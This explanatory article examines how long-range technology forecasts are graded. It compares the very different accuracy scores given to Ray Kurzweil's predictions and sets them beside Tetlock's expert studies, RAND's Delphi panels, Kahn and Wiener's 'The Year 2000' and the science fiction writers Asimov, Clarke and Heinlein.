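# How accurate have long-range technology forecasts by Kurzweil and other futurists been?

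## How long-range forecasts are scored

Futurists publish forecasts about technology and society, often for dates decades away. One of the best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author whose books give dates for hundreds of developments in computing, medicine and daily life. Many of those dates have now passed, and published scores for the share he got right range from 7% to 86%. The highest score comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he graded himself. The scores differ more because graders make different choices when turning a book into a percentage than because they disagree about what happened.

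### From a book to a percentage

Graders first decide which sentences count as predictions, because books about the future also contain hopes, warnings and open questions. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how the research firm Arb did this for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected as much of their nonfiction as it could, pulled out predictions by pattern matching and by hand, and dropped those unrelated to technology.

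The grader then decides whether to split compound sentences into separate predictions. "Phones will have cameras and run for a month on one charge" counts as one false prediction if left whole, or as one true and one false prediction if split.

Most of the predictions that Arb found had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions, where a horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. This is a reasonable workaround, but it means the grader often set the deadline instead of the author.

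The grader then judges whether the predicted event happened. Under strict grading, a prediction is correct only if it came true as written and by its date. Graders can count near misses, which come close in content or date, as correct or incorrect, or exclude them. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in a separate column, which Karnofsky left out when he calculated each writer's hit rate, the share of graded predictions judged correct.

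An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a book from 2000 contains six sentences about life in 2020:

- Most adults in rich countries will carry a pocket computer, and they will talk to it rather than type.
- A video call to another continent will cost almost nothing.
- Cars will drive themselves.
- Paper books will have disappeared.
- Computers may well write music that people enjoy.
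- People will still fly in jet aircraft.

Video calls became nearly free, and people still fly in jets. Paper books survived. The pocket computer arrived, but its owners mostly type. Driverless taxis ran in only a few places in 2020, so the car prediction was a near miss. The music prediction was hedged with "may well", so nothing could have refuted it, and a strict grader excludes it.

| Grader's rule | Correct | Counted | Hit rate |
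|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, whole sentences, jets left out as too obvious | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Strict, whole sentences | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Strict, pocket-computer sentence split in two | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Split, near miss left out | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Split, near miss counted as correct | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Split, near miss and "may well" both counted as correct | 5 | 7 | 71% |

The facts are the same in every row. The sentence about cars also has no date of its own, so a grader who reads it as a claim about a later decade will exclude it as not yet due, which again gives 60%.

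When there are several graders, the score also depends on how their grades are combined. Suppose nine people grade the video-call sentence and all call it true, while only one person grades the paper-books sentence and calls it false. Pooling the votes gives a score of 90%, but counting each prediction once gives 50%. When volunteers grade only parts of a long list, a pooled score partly measures which predictions attracted graders.

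The labels used in grading also affect a forecaster's score. In the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who had graded his own 1990s forecasts about 2025 called 66% of them correct and another 22% "essentially correct". His score is either 66% or 88%, depending on whether the second group counts as correct.

Even a careful hit rate leaves out developments that the forecaster failed to foresee. A commenter on another blog post, *Futurism’s Track Record*, thought that missing developments such as home computers, the web and antibiotics was a more serious failing than making wrong predictions.

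### Difficulty and baselines

If a forecaster makes 20 daring predictions and 4 come true, her hit rate is 20%. If she then adds 20 safe ones, such as that there will still be traffic jams, and 19 come true, her hit rate rises to 58% (23 out of 40), even though her daring predictions are no more reliable than before.

The hit rate doesn't account for difficulty, meaning how far a prediction departed from what informed people already expected at the time. Arb's scorers rated difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if it was expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on. These ratings are guesses, because the scorers had to imagine what had seemed obvious half a century earlier, and a correct prediction tends to look obvious to people who live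 with the result.

A 50% hit rate means little by itself, because it depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Getting half of them right is extraordinary if informed people would have given each one a one-in-twenty chance, but no better than chance if they would have given even odds. Karnofsky admits that he had no clear benchmark for a good score and had to read the predictions and judge for himself.

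A forecaster's score is more informative when compared with a baseline, the score a simple method would get on the same questions. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, suggests polling broadly educated people when the forecast is made, or extending the existing trend in a straight line. Random guessing can also be a baseline if each question has a fixed set of answers. With three possible answers, it would be right about a third of the time. Futurists' books seldom allow these comparisons, because nobody polled the public on the same predictions at the time and the predictions don't come with a fixed set of answers.

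### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasters attach probabilities to their claims, a grader can also measure calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches results. Claims made with 90% confidence should come true 90% of the time. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. For a single forecast it is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

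If a forecaster makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and seven come true, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each hit and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each miss. Her average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If she had said 70% every time, her average would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to her overconfidence and equals (0.9 − 0.7)².

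Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. It is harder to give high probabilities to things that will happen and low ones to things that won't. The rest of the Brier score, which statisticians call refinement, measures this skill.

### Muehlhauser's search for a track record

Muehlhauser did his study for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years out. He first looked for studies that had already graded large collections of such forecasts, but the few he found all had serious limitations. He then gathered old forecasting exercises, planning to grade them himself, but decided that the results would not be worth the effort. He ended up commissioning a new study from researchers whose earlier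 grading had been unusually transparent.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 had "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988 but gave no standard for reliability. Another from the same year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might qualify if wide access means thousands of people, but only the later internet might if it means billions. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370.

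Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but neither of the two sources the graders found had a figure for that year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they used words like "likely" for very different degrees of confidence. Baselines were mostly unavailable. Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be right because, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent forecasting exercises had gone back to check the forecasts.

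The commissioned study also had problems, which Open Philanthropy described in the notes. Its graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the graders counted the forecast as a failure because the figure had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted timing error. Another forecast, that fusion would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000, didn't predict a first occurrence, so it had no such date to grade.

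Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises teach little of value about whether long-range forecasting is feasible, so they give little support either to people who think it is hopeless or to people who practise it. He knew of no study free of these flaws that graded a large and varied set of ten-year forecasts, and he thought Philip Tetlock's work came closest. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making long-range forecasts with probabilities, partly to build a checkable record of its own.

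### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock, a psychologist and political scientist, ran the best-controlled research on expert forecasting. He got the idea in 1984, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), while on a committee about American-Soviet relations where renowned experts made authoritative predictions that contradicted one another. He collected forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialties. They made 82,361 forecasts, according to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

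Each expert answered questions about two countries in their specialty and two outside it. A typical question listed three possible outcomes, such as the governing party losing, keeping or strengthening its majority, and the expert gave each a probability. Because exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing, which popular accounts describe as a "dart-throwing chimpanzee".

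The experts did badly, though not as badly as popular accounts often suggest. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance still happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues look back on the project in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) and confirm that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. The specialists also had trouble beating a formula that projected past rates of change. But Tetlock and colleagues deny that the project showed experts to be no better than random guessing.

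Its most quoted finding is that expert accuracy, as Tetlock later wrote, "declined toward chance five years out". In a class that Edge (2015) transcribed, he said that it is very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than random guessing on five-year questions, and that those who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation.

The scores in the book, reproduced in Open Philanthropy's notes, show a gentler decline in accuracy. In plain units, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years out, and by about 16 on longer questions, usually three to five years out. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Accuracy therefore moved toward chance, but it started close to chance and kept most of its small advantage at five years. The book has almost no evidence beyond that point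 because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due.

Tetlock's better-known Good Judgment Project does not supply the missing evidence on long-range forecasts. Its questions were generally about events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

### Twenty-five years out

Tetlock also asked small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some questions with 10- and 25-year horizons. Both groups estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. The outcomes were known by 2022.

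Tetlock and colleagues picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in change. The researchers compared the forecasts with one baseline that always predicted no change and another that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

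| Subject and horizon | No change | True average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

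Experts on nuclear proliferation showed skill at 10 and 25 years. They gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. They also raised fewer false alarms. Across all horizons, when experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, though both groups beat both baselines. Errors in the border forecasts also grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon as errors in the proliferation forecasts.

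This is enough to refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence for much else. The nuclear result rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Tetlock and colleagues say they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. They also tested how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The proliferation experts had put the risk of nuclear war at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the non-experts had put it at 13% and 18%. If such a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score over those two forecasts would have been worse than the non-experts', at 0.85 against 0.73.

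### From politics to technology

These numbers do not apply directly to technology forecasts. Muehlhauser could not tell whether Tetlock's questions were easier or harder than the ones his own employer faced, and it is equally unclear how they compare with the questions futurists try to answer. Which party will hold a majority two elections from now may be close to unpredictable, but some technologies have improved along steady curves for decades. For those, trend extrapolation (extending a measured curve) provides both a forecasting method and a baseline. An invention without precedent has no curve or base rate, so a futurist predicting when one will arrive has less evidence to use than an economist forecasting next year's growth.

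Technology forecasts also combine very different kinds of questions. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be technically feasible, often too early with their dates, and poor at foreseeing social consequences or which products will sell. No systematic count supports this impression, but it is consistent with Tetlock's 25-year results, where skill depended heavily on the subject.

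The larger difference is that Tetlock wrote his questions in advance, fixed the possible answers and asked many people the same questions, whereas futurists choose their own. Usually nobody else answered a futurist's questions at the time, so a grader has to work out afterwards how surprising each prediction was.

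## Ray Kurzweil's predictions under different graders

Most arguments about Kurzweil's accuracy concern one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the mid to late 1990s. It describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Its predictions are easier to grade than most futurists' because he dated them and explained his reasoning.

### The law of accelerating returns

In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns the basis of his futurism. He came to it as an inventor trying to time his product launches. The law holds that basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, grow exponentially and steadily enough to forecast. Kurzweil traces the price of computation back to the machines of the 1890 US census and finds that it kept falling exponentially through two world wars and the Great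 Depression.

Kurzweil attributes exponential growth to feedback, since engineers use the latest technology to build the next. Improvement in any single technology eventually slows, but the slowdown pushes researchers toward a successor, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, as the fifth such stage. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. For computing, he claims "doubly exponential" growth, in which d itself shrinks over time.

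Kurzweil dates a prediction by extending the curve until it reaches the computing power that a capability needs. He estimated that the human brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2009 and a $4,000 machine to do so by 2019. He also expected a $1,000 computer to reach a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Together, the $1,000 and $4,000 forecasts imply a 5,000-fold gain per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months.

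The price of computing doesn't determine whether people will dictate their letters or let software drive their cars. Kurzweil concedes that nobody can foresee which project, company or standard will win in the market, yet many of his predictions for specific years are about what most people will use.

It is also unclear where the law applies. Kurzweil exempts razors because they are not yet an information technology, but he includes medicine because biologists can now read the genome. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually and would grow by more than a year annually within ten years. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists in 2022, found that it was actually growing by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide at the time. The curve since 1950 was roughly straight or flattening, so extending it would have predicted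 much slower growth than Kurzweil did.

### Kurzweil's own grades

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 for that year, of which 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% together. In his full review that October, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up his 86%.

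Most of the predictions that Kurzweil graded "essentially correct" were late. He argues that a delay of a year or two still vindicates him, because his book made predictions by decade and his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. One of these predictions was a brain-scale supercomputer. In late 2010 the fastest machine had about an eighth of the predicted speed, and IBM was building one that would reach that speed in 2012. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. If speed doubles about once a year, they were describing the same error, because an eightfold shortfall takes three doublings, or about three years, to close.

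He also reads everyday words broadly. He predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and marked this correct because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He predicted that people would carry or sit near "at least a dozen" networked computers, and got close to a dozen by counting the headset and the printer. He marked as correct a prediction that "walking machines" would let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs, and his main example was the iBot, a stair-climbing wheelchair. He listed speech translation twice, once as essentially correct and once as correct, and cited the same iPhone app both times.

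Many of the 115 predictions were correct without such help. Laptops overtook desktops, telephones became mostly wireless, and shops began selling music and films as files. In 2012, after a *Forbes* writer called his predictions for 2009 mostly inaccurate, Kurzweil again pointed to his review (33rd Square, *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions*, 2012).

### Rennie's objections and the case of the 3D chips

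The science journalist John Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) that Kurzweil's clearest hits were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that almost nothing could refute them. For example, Kurzweil said in a 2005 talk that computers would "disappear" by 2010. This is false if taken literally, but if it only means that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, when smartphones were on sale.

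Rennie's example of an unoriginal hit is less convincing. In 1990 Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would give people access to libraries and information services around the world. Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network in 1987. But the newspaper article he cites also described American online services as languishing. Only about 2 million people had internet access in 1990, compared with 124 million in 2000, so it was still bold to predict that online services would succeed.

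Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, saying they discussed a handful of failures and ignored everything he got right. That is a fair complaint about Rennie, who gives examples but no count of his own, though it doesn't make the predictions Rennie criticized any more accurate. Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil dismissed literal readings as "myopic" but relied on exact wording when it helped him. For example, Kurzweil defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that he had never said they would be common.

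Kurzweil predicted that 3D chips, which stack layers of circuits on top of each other, would be "commonly used" by 2009 and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. In January 2010 he told Anissimov that "many if not most" semiconductors were already 3D. In his October review he claimed this only for image sensors and MEMS (microscopic mechanical devices), but still marked the prediction correct. Rennie called 3D chips a niche product and cited a survey projecting that by 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's review includes a similar 6% forecast.

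Graders hardly disagree about the facts behind Kurzweil's prediction that 3D chips would be in common use by 2009. That year, they were common in a few products and rare elsewhere. The prediction contrasts them with "older single-layer chips" in general, so a reader in 1999 would have expected much more than image sensors. Under strict grading, the prediction as a whole is false. A grader who splits the sentence could count the transition as true and the common use as false. Stacked memory became standard later in the 2010s, so the prediction was a near miss. As the next step, Kurzweil predicted that carbon nanotube chips would be the dominant kind by 2019, which did not happen.

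### The volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, avoided the selection problem by having all of the 2009 predictions graded. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. He told the volunteers to allow predictions until 2011 to come true, to interpret each statement as a reader in 1999 would have, to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt, and not to mark predictions down for being trivial.

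The first group of graders made 531 judgments of Kurzweil's predictions, rating 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He said even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, he could offer only an impression.

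Splitting his sentences into separate predictions sometimes helped Kurzweil. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for the one about local roads.

Kurzweil's predictions for twenty years ahead were clearly less accurate than those for ten. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 judgments. About 12% of the judgments were "true", another 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and just over half "false".

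### Luu's strict count

Luu used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Luu rated 59 predictions and judged 4 of them correct, or 7%. Including three doubtful cases that are arguably correct raises that to 7 of 62, or 11%.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
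| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59 for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false" and Kurzweil's grade "10 years off". The volunteers' percentages are shares of judgments rather than of predictions. Partly correct and undecided cases make up the rest.

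The 86% and the 7% therefore describe different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded only his predictions for 2009, whereas more than half of those on Luu's list are for 2019, a year for which the volunteers also found far more failures. Luu graded predictions as written, but the wording came from Wikipedia's editors, who had condensed Kurzweil's text. He also marked a prediction false if any part of it was false. For example, Kurzweil expected both neural networks and genetic algorithms to be in wide use by 2019, and Luu marked this false because only neural networks were. He left out the prediction about the trillion-calculation computer, which he called technically true, because he considers peak speed a silly measure.

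These choices lower Luu's score, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between it and Kurzweil's own. Even if Luu had accepted five times as many predictions, the score would have been about a third.

### Does pooling the votes mislead?

Luu also argued that Armstrong's totals were meaningless because they added up all the graders' votes, even though graders could skip statements. He preferred to average the votes on each statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 round to "true", or about 3% instead of Armstrong's 12%.

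Skipped statements had little effect on the 2019 results. Of the 34 graders, 24 rated every statement. Most of the others rated statements in a random order and stopped early, so their missing ratings don't favour any kind of statement. Four left gaps, and Armstrong found that excluding them didn't change the results. The pooled 12% is best read as the chance that a random grader would call a random statement true.

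Luu's average is a very demanding test. If 26 of 30 people call a statement true and 4 call it false, the average is 1.53, which rounds to "weakly true". By the same test only 32 statements count as false, which leaves 70 in between. Other ways of combining the same votes give higher numbers:

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average below 1.5 | 3 |
| Median vote is "true" | 6 |
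| Average below 2 | 8 |
| Most common vote is "true" | 14 |

The last rule gives 13%, almost the same as the pooled figure. Luu is right that 12% is not literally the share of predictions that came true, but 3% is no better an estimate of that share.

His objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions. Those 531 judgments average about three per statement, and one volunteer made almost a third of them. Armstrong got nearly the same result when he weighted each grader equally, and the random order again protects against a biased selection. But there were so few graders, and the second group's result was 12 points lower, so the data support only a rough figure of 30% to 40%.

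### Hits and misses by subject

Of the 2019 statements, the volunteers rated as most accurate the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. They ranked second the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases would record almost everything they did. The second prediction was much less obvious in 1999.

The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. These concern virtual presence, such as 3D images projected into the eyes during phone calls, or artificial touch so convincing that people would often prefer it for sex. Kurzweil's predictions about the body also did badly, including one that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019.

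A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, writing around 2020, thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation had only recently become good, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect that they would. Luu is less impressed. He found that the correct predictions on his list tended to be safe ones, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, and he sees no reason to reward boldness when the bold predictions fail. That rule is sound, but Kurzweil should still get credit for his prediction about neural networks, which was both bold and correct.

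### Is he right but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he predicts the right developments but gets the dates wrong. If he is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029. If change happens half as fast as he expects, they should be true in 2039. But a higher score at a later date would prove little by itself, because most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any technological optimist's score would rise with time. Nobody seems to have regraded the 2009 list against a later year with a comparable panel, but some individual predictions are clear enough to judge.

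Speech translation is the best example of a prediction that came true late. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but Luu still found them poor in 2022. Samsung, Google and Apple built live call translation into their phones in 2024 and 2025, about 15 years after Kurzweil's date.

Driverless cars arrived later still, and in a different form. Kurzweil expected them on highways by 2009, guided by sensors along the road, and on local roads later. He also predicted that by 2019 the law would forbid people to drive on highways unassisted. By 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, mostly on city streets, but people still did nearly all the driving.

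Kurzweil predicted that virtual reality would be fully immersive by 2010, with images written directly to the retina. In 2026, virtual reality still requires a headset, and no product offers convincing touch over the whole body.

Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy have done worse. In 2001 he expected it to be rising by more than a year every year by 2011. In the United States it rose from about 77 years in 2000 to about 79 in 2024. By 2016, Luu notes, Kurzweil was giving 2029 as the date, so in 15 years his forecast had slipped by 18. In interviews about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he spoke of the early 2030s. In the book he stands by the law of accelerating returns and his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

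No single adjustment to the dates would correct all of these predictions. The supercomputer arrived about three years late, and 3D chips were delayed somewhat longer. The delays grow as the predictions move from computing power to products and to people's habits and bodies, which are progressively harder to predict from the curve.

Kurzweil began forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong, so by his own standard a delay of 15 years is a serious error. Rennie likewise pointed out that a business could have been in trouble if it had launched a product in the 1990s that depended on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation.

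## How other futurists and professional forecasters did

### Polling experts in rounds

Kurzweil made his forecasts alone, while the RAND Corporation, originally the research arm of the US Air Force, tried pooling the judgment of many experts. RAND's 1964 *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, was the first published study to use a method called Delphi.

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who else is on the panel. They might estimate when a technology will arrive or how many people will be alive in 2000. After each round, the researchers send everyone a statistical summary of the answers and the reasons given for extreme ones, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity keeps famous or persuasive members from dominating.

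RAND published both favourable and unfavourable assessments of the Delphi method. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that answers usually converge, mostly between the first and second rounds, and become more accurate with each round where accuracy can be checked. But his evidence on accuracy comes from questions whose answers are easy to check, and a panel guessing about events decades away can also converge on a wrong date. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and advised against using it until experiments had established its principles.

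The 1964 study is hard to grade because it includes forecasts that Muehlhauser found too vague to judge. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, pooled it with 15 other documents. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could verify 435 of them. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, though both beat uninformed guesses.

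Mullins also found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year ones. This may be partly because her scoring rule allowed longer forecasts larger errors. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. An earlier study of technology forecasts by the same firm had found that those more than ten years ahead did worse.

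### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
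2. a good prediction that came true
3. not yet
4. just wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule is stricter than a majority vote. If six experts give a forecast a 2 and two give it a 4, the average is 2.5 and the forecast fails, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among those it rated lowest. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that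 were already visible in 1967.

That supports trend extrapolation, but it also suggests some of the successful forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that there is no poll of experts from the time to show how surprising the list was.

Muehlhauser is more critical of Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to come true. He also considers a milder reading, in which they only agreed that most of the innovations had a good chance of happening, perhaps 65% to 90%.

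He prefers the first reading because the book's next list has 25 "less likely" innovations, which the authors called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all of the first 100 innovations were more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83%.

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. If they were 90% confident in every forecast and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Even at 65% confidence, it would be about 0.29. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have produced a better score of 0.25.

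Karnofsky replies that overconfidence and lack of insight are different faults. He thinks people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but state them with far too much certainty, partly because earlier norms discouraged expressing doubt. The distinction is fair, since a reader could correct for overconfidence by discounting the whole list. But a 45% hit rate shows insight only if the forecasts were difficult, and nobody has established that they were. Kahn and Wiener also did not tell readers that their computing forecasts deserved much more trust than the rest.

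Their list is mostly about what engineers would achieve. In *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, instead reviewed forecasts of growth markets, many of them from the business press of the 1960s and 1970s, and argued that most had failed. He thought forecasters had been dazzled by new technology and had not asked whether it gave customers enough benefit for the price. His sample was not random, and journalists prefer striking forecasts, so it probably makes market forecasting look worse than it is. But his explanation fits the observation in *Futurism’s Track Record* that even an invention with a working prototype may make no commercial sense.

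### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky commissioned Arb's study because he wanted to grade people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. This is better than picking people known for accurate predictions, but it may not be entirely neutral, because writers whose imagined futures soon look silly may be less likely to stay famous, and Asimov also wrote forecasts for newspapers.

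Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. It filled in missing dates and rated difficulty as described earlier, and offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected. The scorers also separated predictions about technology alone from those about its effects on the economy or culture. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

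| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the third group | Hit rate if the third group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The table only narrows Asimov's strict hit rate to between 35% and 44%, because its third group mixes near misses with ambiguous cases.

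Asimov did best on difficult predictions about technology for which he set the date himself. Of the ten predictions in this category, five were right, one was wrong, and four were ambiguous or near misses. His hit rate is 83% without those four and 50% if they count as wrong.

One of Asimov's hits comes from a 1964 article about life in 2014. He expected people to use the screens of their phones for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", as well as for seeing the person they were calling. Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. In 1964 Asimov also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

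Of the predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17, excluding the third group. Clarke's hit rate on these, 58%, is higher than his overall rate of 47%, although harder predictions should fail more often. The difference could be chance, because there are so few predictions, or the difficulty ratings may be unreliable.

Karnofsky was less impressed by Clarke's hits than by Asimov's, because in many of his hits Clarke had predicted that progress would be unexciting. For example, he predicted in 1950 that the first spacecraft to explore the planets would be unmanned. Heinlein's hits were often obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

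### Is that record "fine"?

Karnofsky rates Asimov as impressive, Heinlein as bad and Clarke as somewhere in between, and calls the overall record "fine". In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb's own account of the study, Leech (2022) says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

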